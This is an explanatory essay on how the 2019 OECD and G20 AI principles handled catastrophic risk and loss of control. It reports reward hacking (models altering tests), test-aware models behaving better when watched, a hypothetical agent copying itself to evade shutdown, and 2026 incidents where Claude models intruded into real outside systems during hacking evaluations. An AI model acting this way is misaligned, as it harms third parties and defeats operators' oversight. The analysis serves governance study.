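# How the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019 handled catastrophic risk, and what the Bletchley Declaration changed

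## What were the OECD and G20 AI principles, and what force did they have?

The OECD AI Principles and the G20 AI Principles are two nearly identical sets of guidelines for artificial intelligence, which governments adopted within three weeks of each other in May and June 2019. They were the first AI principles agreed between governments. Under both, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe", and the people and organisations that build and run them should be accountable for how they work. Neither set mentions catastrophe, mass death or an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

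Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety, at a summit in the United Kingdom on 1 November 2023 (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning mainly highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time.

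### The dangers at issue

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a software agent told to shut down might instead copy itself to machines its operators cannot reach. Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of AI to help kill or injure very many people, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a virus more contagious. Catastrophic harm is mass death or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a long failure of power and water supplies across a continent.

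Harm is catastrophic because of its size, whatever its cause. An AI agent that ignores an order to stop and deletes one company's files is out of control, but the result is not a catastrophe. The Bletchley Declaration mentions both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", and harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", but it does not define "catastrophic".

### How the OECD made its text

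The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body, founded in 1961, in which mostly wealthy countries compare policies and agree common standards. It had 36 members in 2019 and has 38 now. Its work on AI began with a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of member governments, decided to set up a group of experts to outline principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI", according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

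More than 50 experts took part in the group, which met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee, led it. The OECD list of participants includes many government officials, along with people from IBM, Microsoft, trade unions, privacy campaigns and universities. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind came as invited experts, so two of the companies trying to build very general AI were represented. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also had people in the group, though none of them was an OECD member. The list includes no one from China or India.

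The experts' report to the OECD set out a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life. The committee drew up a draft from their work, in consultation with other OECD bodies, and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted the draft at a meeting of ministers in Paris on 22 May, a year after the committee decided to form the group of experts. Six countries from outside the organisation signed up on the same day: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. That brought the total to 42 governments, according to the OECD (2019) announcement.

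### The ten points

The OECD Recommendation as first adopted has two sections. Section 1 contains five principles, addressed largely to "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The lifecycle runs from design and data collection through testing and deployment to operation and retirement. In brief, the five principles are:

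- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards benefits for people and the planet.
- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: AI actors should make people aware when they are dealing with AI, and enable those it affects adversely to challenge the outcome.
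- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles.

Section 2 is advice to governments:

- 2.1: invest in research and development, and in open datasets.
- 2.2: foster the digital infrastructure that AI needs, and ways to share data and know-how.
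- 2.3: make room for controlled testing, and adapt regulation so that it encourages innovation and competition.
- 2.4: teach people the skills to use AI, and help workers through the changes it brings.
- 2.5: co-operate across borders, including on technical standards and common measures of progress.

Only one of the ten principles, 1.4, has safety in its heading, so any argument about how they handle catastrophic risk has to rely mostly on its few lines. The advice to governments does not cover emergencies, dangerous capabilities or when a state should forbid a system.

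### A political commitment

The OECD Council's two main instruments are Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. In the note on legal instruments that accompanied the 2019 text, the OECD said that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force" because they represent the political will of the governments that adhere to them, and that those governments are expected to do their utmost to implement them fully. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains, though it has no legal duty to. The current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which includes the revisions of November 2023 and May 2024, puts this slightly less strongly, calling a Recommendation a "political commitment" that adherents should do their best to implement.

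On either description, a government that ignored the principles would break no law, though it would lose some standing with its peers, who could question it in committee. Companies were not parties to the principles. Governments committed themselves to "promote and implement" them and called on all AI actors to do the same "according to their respective roles", but this call placed no obligation on developers, even those who agreed with it.

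The AI principles had some influence even though they were not binding. On the day it adopted them, the OECD pointed to its earlier standards, particularly its privacy guidelines, which were also non-binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Such standards, which lawyers call soft law, take effect when legislators and regulators copy them. In a report on the first five years, the OECD (2024) found that the national principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflected its own, that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye had built on them in their national strategies, and that the European Union's AI Act had adopted the definition of an "AI system" from the November 2023 version.

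That report calls for some caution because the OECD was judging its own standard, partly based on what governments told it. It counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, but governments had many other reasons to write one. The OECD's examples of what most strategies had in common with the principles were inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, research investment and skills building. They did not include robustness, security or safety. The examples may not be exhaustive, but they suggest that influence on national policy in general is weak evidence of influence on safety.

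The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* states that new members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has worked jointly with the OECD since July 2024, must also adhere to the OECD Recommendation. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), and the OECD records that it joined the partnership in February 2026. This condition gives governments a reason to sign but does little to make them change how anyone builds AI.

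### What the G20 changed

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum of large rich and developing economies that began with finance and now covers most areas of international policy. In 2019 its members were 19 countries and the European Union. Egypt attended as a guest that year on behalf of the African Union, which has since joined. Today's members account for 85% of the world's output and about two-thirds of its people, according to *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group.

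G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD vote. AI was on the agenda of G20 talks for the first time. On the opening day, The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention was on whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's principles, because China and Russia had not signed them.

The G20 (2019) ministers attached an annex to their statement, the G20 AI Principles, that reproduces all ten points of the OECD Recommendation as first adopted. Apart from American spelling, the wording is the same, including the duty to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", but the ministers framed the principles differently.

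In the opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the five principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which the ministers described as "guidance for consideration by policy makers". In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The G20 governments therefore backed the standards for people who build and run AI more firmly than the advice addressed to governments.

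They also stated in the body of their text that the principles "are non-binding". The G20 (2019) leaders' declaration, from the Osaka summit of 28 and 29 June, says that the heads of state and government "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". Welcoming a text is weaker than adopting it. The annex also has no equivalent of the OECD clauses in which governments commit to promote and implement the principles, call on AI actors to do the same, and instruct a committee to monitor what happens.

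The G20 annex also left out the OECD's definitions. In the OECD Recommendation as first adopted, governments agreed on the meaning of five terms: AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI knowledge, AI actors and stakeholders. The annex uses all five terms without defining them. This could matter if a laboratory trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house. Under the OECD's definitions, the laboratory is clearly an AI actor, because model building is a phase of the lifecycle. Under the annex alone, a government could argue that the principles concern only systems in use. The OECD's meanings probably carry over, since a footnote to the annex gives the OECD text as its source, but nothing governments agreed to in the annex rules out a different meaning.

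| | OECD Recommendation as first adopted | G20 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 May 2019 | 8–9 June 2019 |
| Governments | 36 members and 6 others | 19 countries and the European Union |
| Five principles | governments "promote and implement" them | the G20 "supports" them |
| Advice to governments | governments "implement" it | the G20 "takes note of" it |
| Definitions | five | none |
| Monitoring | report to the Council within five years | none in the annex |
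| Legal force | none, but an expectation of best efforts | none, and expressly "non-binding" |

### Why the G20 version mattered

Six G20 countries were not among the 42 that had signed up in Paris: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. At the end of 2023, all six were still absent from the OECD list of adherents. Over that period, the G20 annex was their link to the 2019 principles. Their inclusion matters for catastrophic risks because an engineered virus could spread beyond OECD countries, and a standard for advanced AI without China would have left out one of the few countries able to build it.

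The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes the G20 as a "diplomatic hub" where rival powers have to settle on minimum norms. The events of June 2019 seem to fit that description. China and Russia agreed to a passage on human rights and democratic values that other governments had negotiated, and China had no one on the list of experts. But the annex was not binding, and it left each government free to decide what the words meant. This weak commitment seems to be a large part of why they agreed so quickly.

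At their Rome summit in 2021, G20 leaders pledged to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles". The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022), a scorecard from the University of Toronto, gives a rough outside measure of what members did next. Each member received +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. China and India scored +1, as did the United States and the United Kingdom. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia scored 0, as did Germany, Canada and Australia, and South Africa scored −1. The average was +0.45, or 73% on the group's scale. OECD membership made no obvious difference. But the pledge covered the principles as a whole, with particular attention to small firms and start-ups, so a government could score well without doing anything about dangerous systems.

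G20 ministers still refer to the G20 AI Principles of 2019. Meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, they agreed new "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies", which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents as a programme of research funding, commercialisation and the adoption of trusted technology. In the G20 text from that meeting, the ministers acknowledged the 2019 principles as part of their "prior work on AI".

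## What did "robust, secure and safe" mean in 2019?

Principle 1.4 of the OECD Recommendation, as first adopted, has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) sets a standard for AI systems. Paragraph (b) gives AI actors a duty to keep records that make a system traceable, and paragraph (c) gives them a duty to manage the system's risks systematically.

Under paragraph (a), AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they "function appropriately" and do not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This applies to normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and "other adverse conditions". A system therefore does not meet this standard if it works well in ordinary use but becomes dangerous when someone misuses it in a predictable way.

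### The standard for AI systems

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), which draws on the work of the expert group behind the principles, gives the fullest explanation from the time. It defines robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions", including digital security risks. It defines a safe system as one that poses no unreasonable safety risk in normal or foreseeable use or misuse at any point in its life. The definition of safety only restates the principle, so the meaning of "safe" depends almost entirely on what counts as "unreasonable".

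The OECD did not define "secure" separately, but many of its examples concern attackers who interfere with a system. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, or design an input to fool a finished model. In one experiment the OECD described, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with close to 100% confidence. A sticker on a stop sign could similarly trick a driverless car. Security failures can therefore make a system unsafe, and the OECD gave the examples of driverless cars and AI-powered home appliances, which hackers could take over and adjust remotely.

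The words "entire lifecycle" include the period before release, but the conditions in paragraph (a) fit that period less well because most of them are conditions of use. If a model does something dangerous while a laboratory is still training it, nobody is using it in the ordinary sense. The phrase that comes closest to covering this case is "other adverse conditions", which the OECD left undefined.

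"Function appropriately" is not defined either. The natural standard is the purpose people gave the system, because in 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" in November 2023. The new definition is more accurate, but whether a system is functioning appropriately is harder to judge if nobody wrote its objective down.

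### When is a risk unreasonable?

The OECD left this threshold to other laws. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD's web page explaining the principle, notes that existing laws in areas such as consumer protection already identify unreasonable safety risks. Governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. The page now shows the 2024 wording of the principle, but its commentary still treats traceability and risk management as part of it. The OECD moved both to Principle 1.5 in May 2024, so the commentary was probably written for the original text.

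Canadian law shows the kind of test the OECD had in mind. The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act defines a danger to health or safety as an "unreasonable hazard" that arises from a product's "normal or foreseeable use" and could reasonably be expected to cause death, among other harms. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness explaining this definition to a parliamentary committee gave chain saws and kitchen knives as examples of reasonable dangers, because the danger is part of what makes them useful. Industry standards help draw the line for other products.

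On this approach, a risk can be serious and still be reasonable. A kitchen knife can kill, but it has to be sharp to be useful. A kettle with a handle that comes off poses an unreasonable risk, because the loose handle helps nobody and the maker could easily fix it. This reasoning works well for products that can hurt only a few people at a time, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a very useful product that might, in rare cases, kill millions.

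Engineers have used similar language for decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for people who write safety into technical standards. Its first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" and described it as the most favourable balance between several factors, including human behaviour. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), came out 20 years before the OECD adopted its text. It covers the complete life cycle of a product, process or service, including both its intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

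| | OECD Recommendation as first adopted | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Government of Canada, product safety act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI systems | products, processes and services | products for non-commercial use |
| Period | "entire lifecycle" | "complete life cycle" | no stated period, but hazards may be "existing or potential" |
| Conditions | normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, other adverse conditions | intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | normal or foreseeable use |
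| Threshold | no "unreasonable safety risk" | no "unacceptable risk of harm" (first edition) | no "unreasonable hazard" |

The wording of Principle 1.4 very likely came from product safety, though its similarity to the two texts does not prove that the OECD's drafters copied from either. The evidence is in the OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, whose passage on product safety uses almost the same words as the principle, with "products" in place of "AI systems". Parts of the book's chapter on AI applications also build on the work of the OECD's Working Party on Consumer Product Safety. When the OECD reviewed the principles in 2024, all its examples of laws against unreasonable safety risks were about self-driving cars, in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom.

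The OECD's Principle 1.4 went further than the product-safety texts in two respects. Its phrases "other adverse conditions" and "function appropriately" have no counterpart in the other columns of the table, and it covers systems that are not sold to consumers.

### Foreseeable misuse

Under the idea of foreseeable misuse, makers can't blame every accident on customers who ignored the manual. *7 things to know if you sell, import or manufacture consumer products*, a guide from the Canadian business federation CFIB, includes "foreseeable misuse" among the questions for deciding whether a company has a safety incident to report. If it does, it has two days to inform the government.

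The ISO 14971 standard for medical devices defines foreseeable misuse more exactly, as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", according to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy. The entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives the same definition and adds in notes that the behaviour may come from amateurs or professionals and that the misuse may be intentional.

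Intentional misuse in this sense does not necessarily include a determined attack. The Johner Institute also describes a separate category, "abnormal use", which includes sabotage and gross negligence. It covers, for example, a hospital technician disabling the safety alarms on a respirator. In this tradition, a maker's ordinary work includes predicting that somebody will take a shortcut, but someone else may be responsible for sabotage.

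The OECD adopted the idea without these limits. Principle 1.4 does not include the word "reasonably", mention predictable behaviour or exclude sabotage. On its explanatory page, the OECD also advised AI actors to guard against risks from uses they did not design a system for. The word "foreseeable" still sets some limit, though, and a maker could argue that it did not foresee a kind of misuse that had never happened.

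### Records and risk management

Under paragraph (b), AI actors should ensure traceability for datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries. The OECD distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular result. Traceability mainly means keeping records of where data came from and how they were cleaned, though not necessarily keeping the data themselves. Such records help investigators after something has gone wrong and help developers avoid repeating a mistake, but they do little to limit the damage from a first accident.

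Paragraph (c) looks ahead. AI actors should apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of the lifecycle on a continuous basis, for risks that include privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The duty depends on their roles, the context and their ability to act, so a small firm that uses someone else's model has less to do than the laboratory that trained it. The OECD set out the approach in six steps:

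1. Define the system's objectives, functions and properties in their context.
2. Identify the people and organisations involved, including those whom the system affects indirectly.
3. Assess the potential effects on them, both benefits and risks.
4. Choose measures that are in proportion to the risk, taking into account the likelihood of harm, the potential benefits and the organisation's own goals.
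5. Put the measures into practice.
6. Monitor and evaluate the results, and use them to improve the system.

As part of this procedure, the OECD advised balancing a system's potential harm against the cost of making it transparent and accountable, with stricter requirements where life and liberty are at stake. The OECD's explanatory page also lists safety and security among the protections that cost money. An organisation may therefore leave some risk in place if removing it would be too expensive, but the OECD gave no formula for setting that limit.

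The OECD also advised policymakers to count aggregate harm, meaning the sum of many small harms. Its example was a small set of AI tools that lenders, insurers and employers all use, so that one error causes setbacks in many places. If a credit model wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand and lenders use it for 20 million applications a year, 20,000 people a year lose a loan they should have had, though each case may look minor to the lender that handles it. The OECD wanted risk managers to look beyond individual users, but it had in mind many minor harms rather than a single disaster.

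### The six steps for a driverless car

A driverless taxi suits this procedure well. Its objective is to carry passengers safely, and the company can restrict it to certain streets, speeds and weather. It mainly affects passengers, pedestrians and other road users. The companies involved include the carmaker, the software producer and the sensor makers.

For the third step, the company can compare its cars' crashes per million kilometres with those of human drivers. It can simulate rare events, such as a child running into the street. Google trained its cars on more than 4.8 million simulated kilometres a day, according to the OECD.

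Suppose the company has 10,000 cars and expects them to cause 40 serious injuries over their working lives. A second set of sensors would cost $2,000 a car, or $20 million, and tests suggest it would prevent 25 of the injuries. The company and its regulator may disagree about whether it is reasonable to leave the sensors out, but both know the question is whether preventing about 25 serious injuries is worth $20 million. After fitting the sensors, the company can check whether injuries fall, and it can take the cars off the road if they do not.

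The inputs are imperfect even here. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a United Nations group on vehicle regulation has worked on a catalogue of AI risks that includes insufficient test coverage and limited failure detection. The company can still estimate the crash rate in the third step. That estimate may be too low because of such problems, but more driving will improve it.

### The six steps for a general-purpose model

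In a draft of its machinery standard, ISO 12100, ISO puts setting the limits of use, space and time before identifying hazards. That first step is difficult for a general-purpose model, which can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Its developer can describe what the model is able to do, but customers decide what to use it for, often after release. A driverless taxi has all three limits, but a model that anyone can reach over the internet has few natural limits on its use or location, so the developer would have to impose them.

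The second step then has no clear boundary, because nearly anyone might use the model and it could affect people who have never heard of it.

The failure rate of the third step is unknown. Suppose a developer puts a million questions to a model and gets no dangerous answer. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, with 95% confidence. At a billion questions a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 dangerous answers daily. This limit holds only if the test questions are a random sample of the real ones, which they will not be if some users are deliberately looking for questions the developer missed.

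To assess the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would also need to know how often a dangerous answer leads to mass death, and there is no record of past cases to estimate that from. Engineers were still building methods for this kind of assessment well after 2019. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) aimed to contribute to the developing field of safety engineering for general-purpose models.

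Without a figure from the third step, the developer cannot judge what would be proportionate in the fourth. The developer knows what a delay or a stronger safeguard would cost but can only guess at the harm. The known cost may therefore be given too much weight, particularly since the procedure allows an organisation to consider its own goals. The developer can still carry out the fifth step, for example by filtering requests or limiting access. Monitoring, the sixth step, will catch frequent errors that do limited damage, but it will come too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

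The procedure still has some use for a general-purpose model, because a developer that followed the six steps honestly would at least learn which questions it could not answer. The OECD did not say whether the developer should then delay the release, assume the worst or do something else.

### A broad and a narrow reading

"Safety" in Principle 1.4 can be read broadly, to cover any danger to people, however large or unfamiliar, or narrowly, to cover only the ordinary product risks that the drafters discussed, such as crashes and hacked appliances.

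Lawyers would normally use the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to interpret this phrase. Its rules begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the text's purpose. Readers can then consult the drafting history to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. Neither the OECD Recommendation nor the G20 AI Principles is a treaty, so the rules apply only by analogy, but they are a sensible way to organise the arguments.

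The best argument for the broad reading is that it would be strange if a driverless car that may kill one pedestrian could pose an unreasonable safety risk, but a system that may kill a million people could not. The wording sets no upper limit on harm, and the phrase "other adverse conditions" is open-ended. The OECD governments recognised in the preamble that future uses of AI and their implications "may be hard to foresee", and the OECD described the standard in the background note as flexible enough to last. Law often works this way, in that a general duty to take reasonable care can apply to machines that did not exist when judges first stated it.

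The best argument for the narrow reading is that "unreasonable safety risk" was already in use as a term, and the OECD itself referred readers to consumer law for its meaning. The examples in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* also support this reading. In the book's foreword, Angel Gurría, then the OECD's secretary-general, described the aim as a shared understanding of AI "in the present and near term". In the preamble to the 2019 text, the OECD governments listed concerns about jobs, competition, inequality, democracy, human rights, privacy and digital security, but not physical safety or mass death.

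The two readings differ on whether "unreasonable" is a general standard that people can apply to new dangers or a reference to existing tests. The broad reading seems to better describe what the words allow. The drafters' examples show what they were thinking about, but examples do not usually limit a general rule, and the OECD deliberately chose flexible language. The narrow reading probably better describes what governments expected to do in 2019, which was to adapt familiar safety rules to products with AI in them.

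Even a government that read Principle 1.4 broadly would still have lacked guidance on how to act on it. Courts gradually define "reasonable care" by deciding cases, but no court was responsible for interpreting the principle. A government applying it to a catastrophic risk would have had to decide for itself what chance of mass death was low enough.

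## Could the 2019 wording cover loss of control?

To apply the 2019 principles to loss of control, a government would have to combine the safety standard in Principle 1.4 with the definition of the lifecycle and the safeguards in Principle 1.2. Whether that works depends partly on how operators could lose control, which in turn depends on how developers make AI models.

### Why a trained model may not do what its developers intended

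In traditional software, a programmer writes the instructions the computer follows. The developers of a modern AI model instead write a training procedure that scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make high-scoring outputs more common. The score only approximates what the developers want, and they cannot simply read the model's aims from the numbers afterwards.

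Suppose developers want a model to repair faulty programs, and they reward it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program or by altering the tests. Researchers call altering the tests reward hacking. If the developers do not notice the difference, training reinforces both habits, and the model learns something closer to "make the tests pass" than "repair the program".

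Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described milder examples of this from its own training in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In about 2% to 3% of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos 5, an automated check found that the model had recognised a constraint and then justified getting around it. The most common justification, in 42% of those episodes, was that the tests would not check whether it had followed the constraint.

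Such habits can carry over to more harmful behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of another model to hack its rewards, then gave it a simulated task that it could complete only by attacking an outside company. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

Testing can miss such problems because a model can detect signs that it is in a test, such as an implausible scenario, and behave better than it would in real use. If a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. Running more tests would not bring that figure closer to 10%. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as models become more capable.

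### The case for coverage

Principle 1.4(a) requires AI systems to "function appropriately" even in "other adverse conditions", and it does not specify why a system might fail. Ignoring an order to stop is not part of any system's purpose. On this argument, a model with an unwanted goal is defective, and the developer can recognise the defect without knowing how the goal arose.

The standard also applies before release. The OECD's lifecycle includes a stage called "verification and validation". *The technical landscape*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 book on AI, describes this stage as running and tuning models, with tests of their performance. So a laboratory that saw a model resist shutdown during a test would have found a fault at a stage the principles cover. After release, operators are supposed to keep assessing a system's effects, including unintended ones.

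Principle 1.2 also includes "capacity for human determination". The OECD's explanation of the original wording called for "values-alignment" in AI systems and, where the context requires it, "capacity for human intervention and oversight". Loss-of-control researchers use much the same language.

The OECD also knew that AI systems could surprise the people who built them. *Public policy considerations* (OECD, 2019), another chapter of the book, lists systems that "change their own behaviour in unforeseen ways" among the ways AI differs from earlier technology. The experts who drafted the description of an AI system wanted it to suit long time horizons as well as short ones.

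The OECD governments said that the five principles are complementary and "should be considered as a whole". A lawyer could therefore read Principles 1.2 and 1.4 together and argue that an AI system functions appropriately only while people can still decide what it does.

### Human determination and human-defined objectives

The OECD's examples of human determination concern AI scores that help people sentence criminals, grant credit, award places in education or screen job applicants. The person "in the loop" is there to consider the social context and to make sure that a score is not the only basis for a decision. This protects the defendant or applicant, and it works because the system makes a recommendation and then waits for a person to decide. An AI agent can take thousands of steps on its own, so its operators need a way to notice trouble and interrupt it. The words "capacity for human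 determination" could cover that kind of control, but the OECD's examples do not include it.

The 2019 definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", but this is a weak argument for excluding a system that pursues a goal no human defined from the definition, and so from the principles. The developers did give the system objectives, and it is still an AI system if it fails to follow them.

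The main problem is that the definition has a term for the objectives people set but none for the objectives a model learns. This makes it hard to state a duty to check that the two match. A developer following the OECD's six steps of risk management would begin by writing down the system's objectives. If the developer wrote "repair faulty programs", no later step would specifically direct anyone to check whether the model had learned to do that or to alter the tests instead.

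The OECD's digital policy committee approved a definition of AI without "human-defined" on 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. *What is AI?*, the OECD's commentary on the new definition, explains that a language model's objectives may be implicit in its training data, that the engineer "may not know" what they are, and that some systems develop sub-objectives of their own. It also maintains that people can always trace a system's objectives back to the human who began its development. That helps assign responsibility, but a developer can be the origin of a goal without choosing it or knowing it exists.

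### The limits of the duties

Even if the principles cover a goal that a system has learned, they may not require anyone to do enough about it. The safeguards in Principle 1.2 need only be "consistent with the state of art", meaning the best methods available at the time. The same limit applies to traceability under 1.4(b) and accountability under 1.5. Risk management under 1.4(c) depends on each AI actor's "ability to act".

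This is sensible for most products, because nobody should have to fit a safety device that does not exist, and the duty becomes stricter as engineers invent better ones. But the duty is inadequate when even the best available method does not make the product safe enough. Anthropic says that making extremely powerful future models robustly aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, is an unsolved technical challenge. A developer that used every known method on such a model would have met the duty in Principle 1.2, even if the methods did not work.

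Principle 1.4(a) is the exception because it makes no allowance for the state of the art. A system that poses an unreasonable safety risk fails to meet it even if nobody knows how to make the system safer. But the principle sets a standard for systems and doesn't give anyone in particular a duty to act.

The obvious answer to a system that nobody can make safe is to switch it off or not to build it. The 2019 text covers switching it off in one sentence, in the definition of the lifecycle, which states that the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point" while it is in operation. This describes what operators can do but sets no conditions under which they must do it. It also assumes that they are still able to, and it does not mention halting a model's training. The OECD added a clause on overriding and decommissioning systems in 2024.

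No clause covers whether a system should be built. The lifecycle starts with planning and design, after someone has decided to go ahead. In Principle 2.3, the OECD advised governments to support an "agile transition" from research to deployment, though only for trustworthy systems. It came closest to the question in the 2019 book, where it noted that a human rights assessment might find AI "unfit for use" in some high-risk contexts. That finding would rule out a particular use of AI, such as sentencing criminals, but a laboratory could still train the underlying model.

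### Four intrusions during tests in 2026

A series of incidents at Anthropic shows how the 2019 clauses would apply to a real failure. The OECD had revised its text twice by then, so the example tests the original wording rather than the rules in force at the time.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model entered the real computer systems of outside organisations without permission. Anthropic later found a fourth such incident, from January. A much larger search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

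All four incidents happened during hacking tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also didn't limit where it could search. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the aim was to measure what they could do. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

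Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped once it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it could not abort its task.

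Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. It changed its view in September. Mythos 5's written reasoning had repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic then reran the model from points partway through the incident, with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

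These incidents meet only half of the definition of loss of control. The models acted against their operators' intentions, but the operators could have stopped them if they had been watching. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. The harm was far from catastrophic. Still, if the 2019 wording could not cover these incidents, it would be unlikely to cover worse ones.

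### The incidents, clause by clause

| 2019 clause | Did it apply? | What it would have required | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI system and lifecycle | Yes: people had set the task, and testing is a lifecycle phase | Nothing by themselves | No one |
| 1.2(b), human determination | Yes, if it includes interrupting a system | A way to notice and halt a run | Anthropic and Irregular |
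| 1.3, transparency | Arguably | Telling the affected organisations that an AI system was involved | Anthropic |
| 1.4(a), safe functioning | Clearly only on the broad reading | A model that stays out of real systems even when the test is badly set up | No one named |
| 1.4(b), traceability | Yes | Records of each run | Anthropic and Irregular |
| 1.4(c), risk management | Yes | Checks on the network before the tests and monitoring during them | Anthropic and Irregular, according to their roles |
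| 1.5, accountability | Yes | Answering for all of the above | Anthropic and Irregular |
| 2.3(a), controlled testing | Barely: these were private tests | Considering controlled environments for testing AI | Governments |

Principle 1.4(c) would have been the most useful. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both measures are ordinary risk management that the two companies could easily have carried out, so neither company could have used the limits in the clause as an excuse.

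Traceability worked, but slowly. Anthropic could reconstruct the incidents months later because it had kept detailed records. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves. But the January incident went unnoticed until August, and Principle 1.4(b) sets no deadline for reading the records.

It is harder to say whether the models "functioned appropriately". They pursued the objective people had given them, which was to find the hidden information, and no instruction told them where to stop, but they did not behave as any reasonable operator would have wanted. Of Anthropic's two assessments, made about six weeks apart, one leans towards saying they functioned appropriately and the other towards saying they did not. The 2019 definition points towards yes because it mentions only the objectives people set. However, the faulty connection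 could count as one of the "other adverse conditions" in which a system should still be safe, which supports answering no.

The word "safety" is another obstacle. The models damaged and exposed data but injured no one, so on the narrow reading they may have posed no safety risk. The OECD's examples of security don't fit well either, because in this case the AI system was the attacker.

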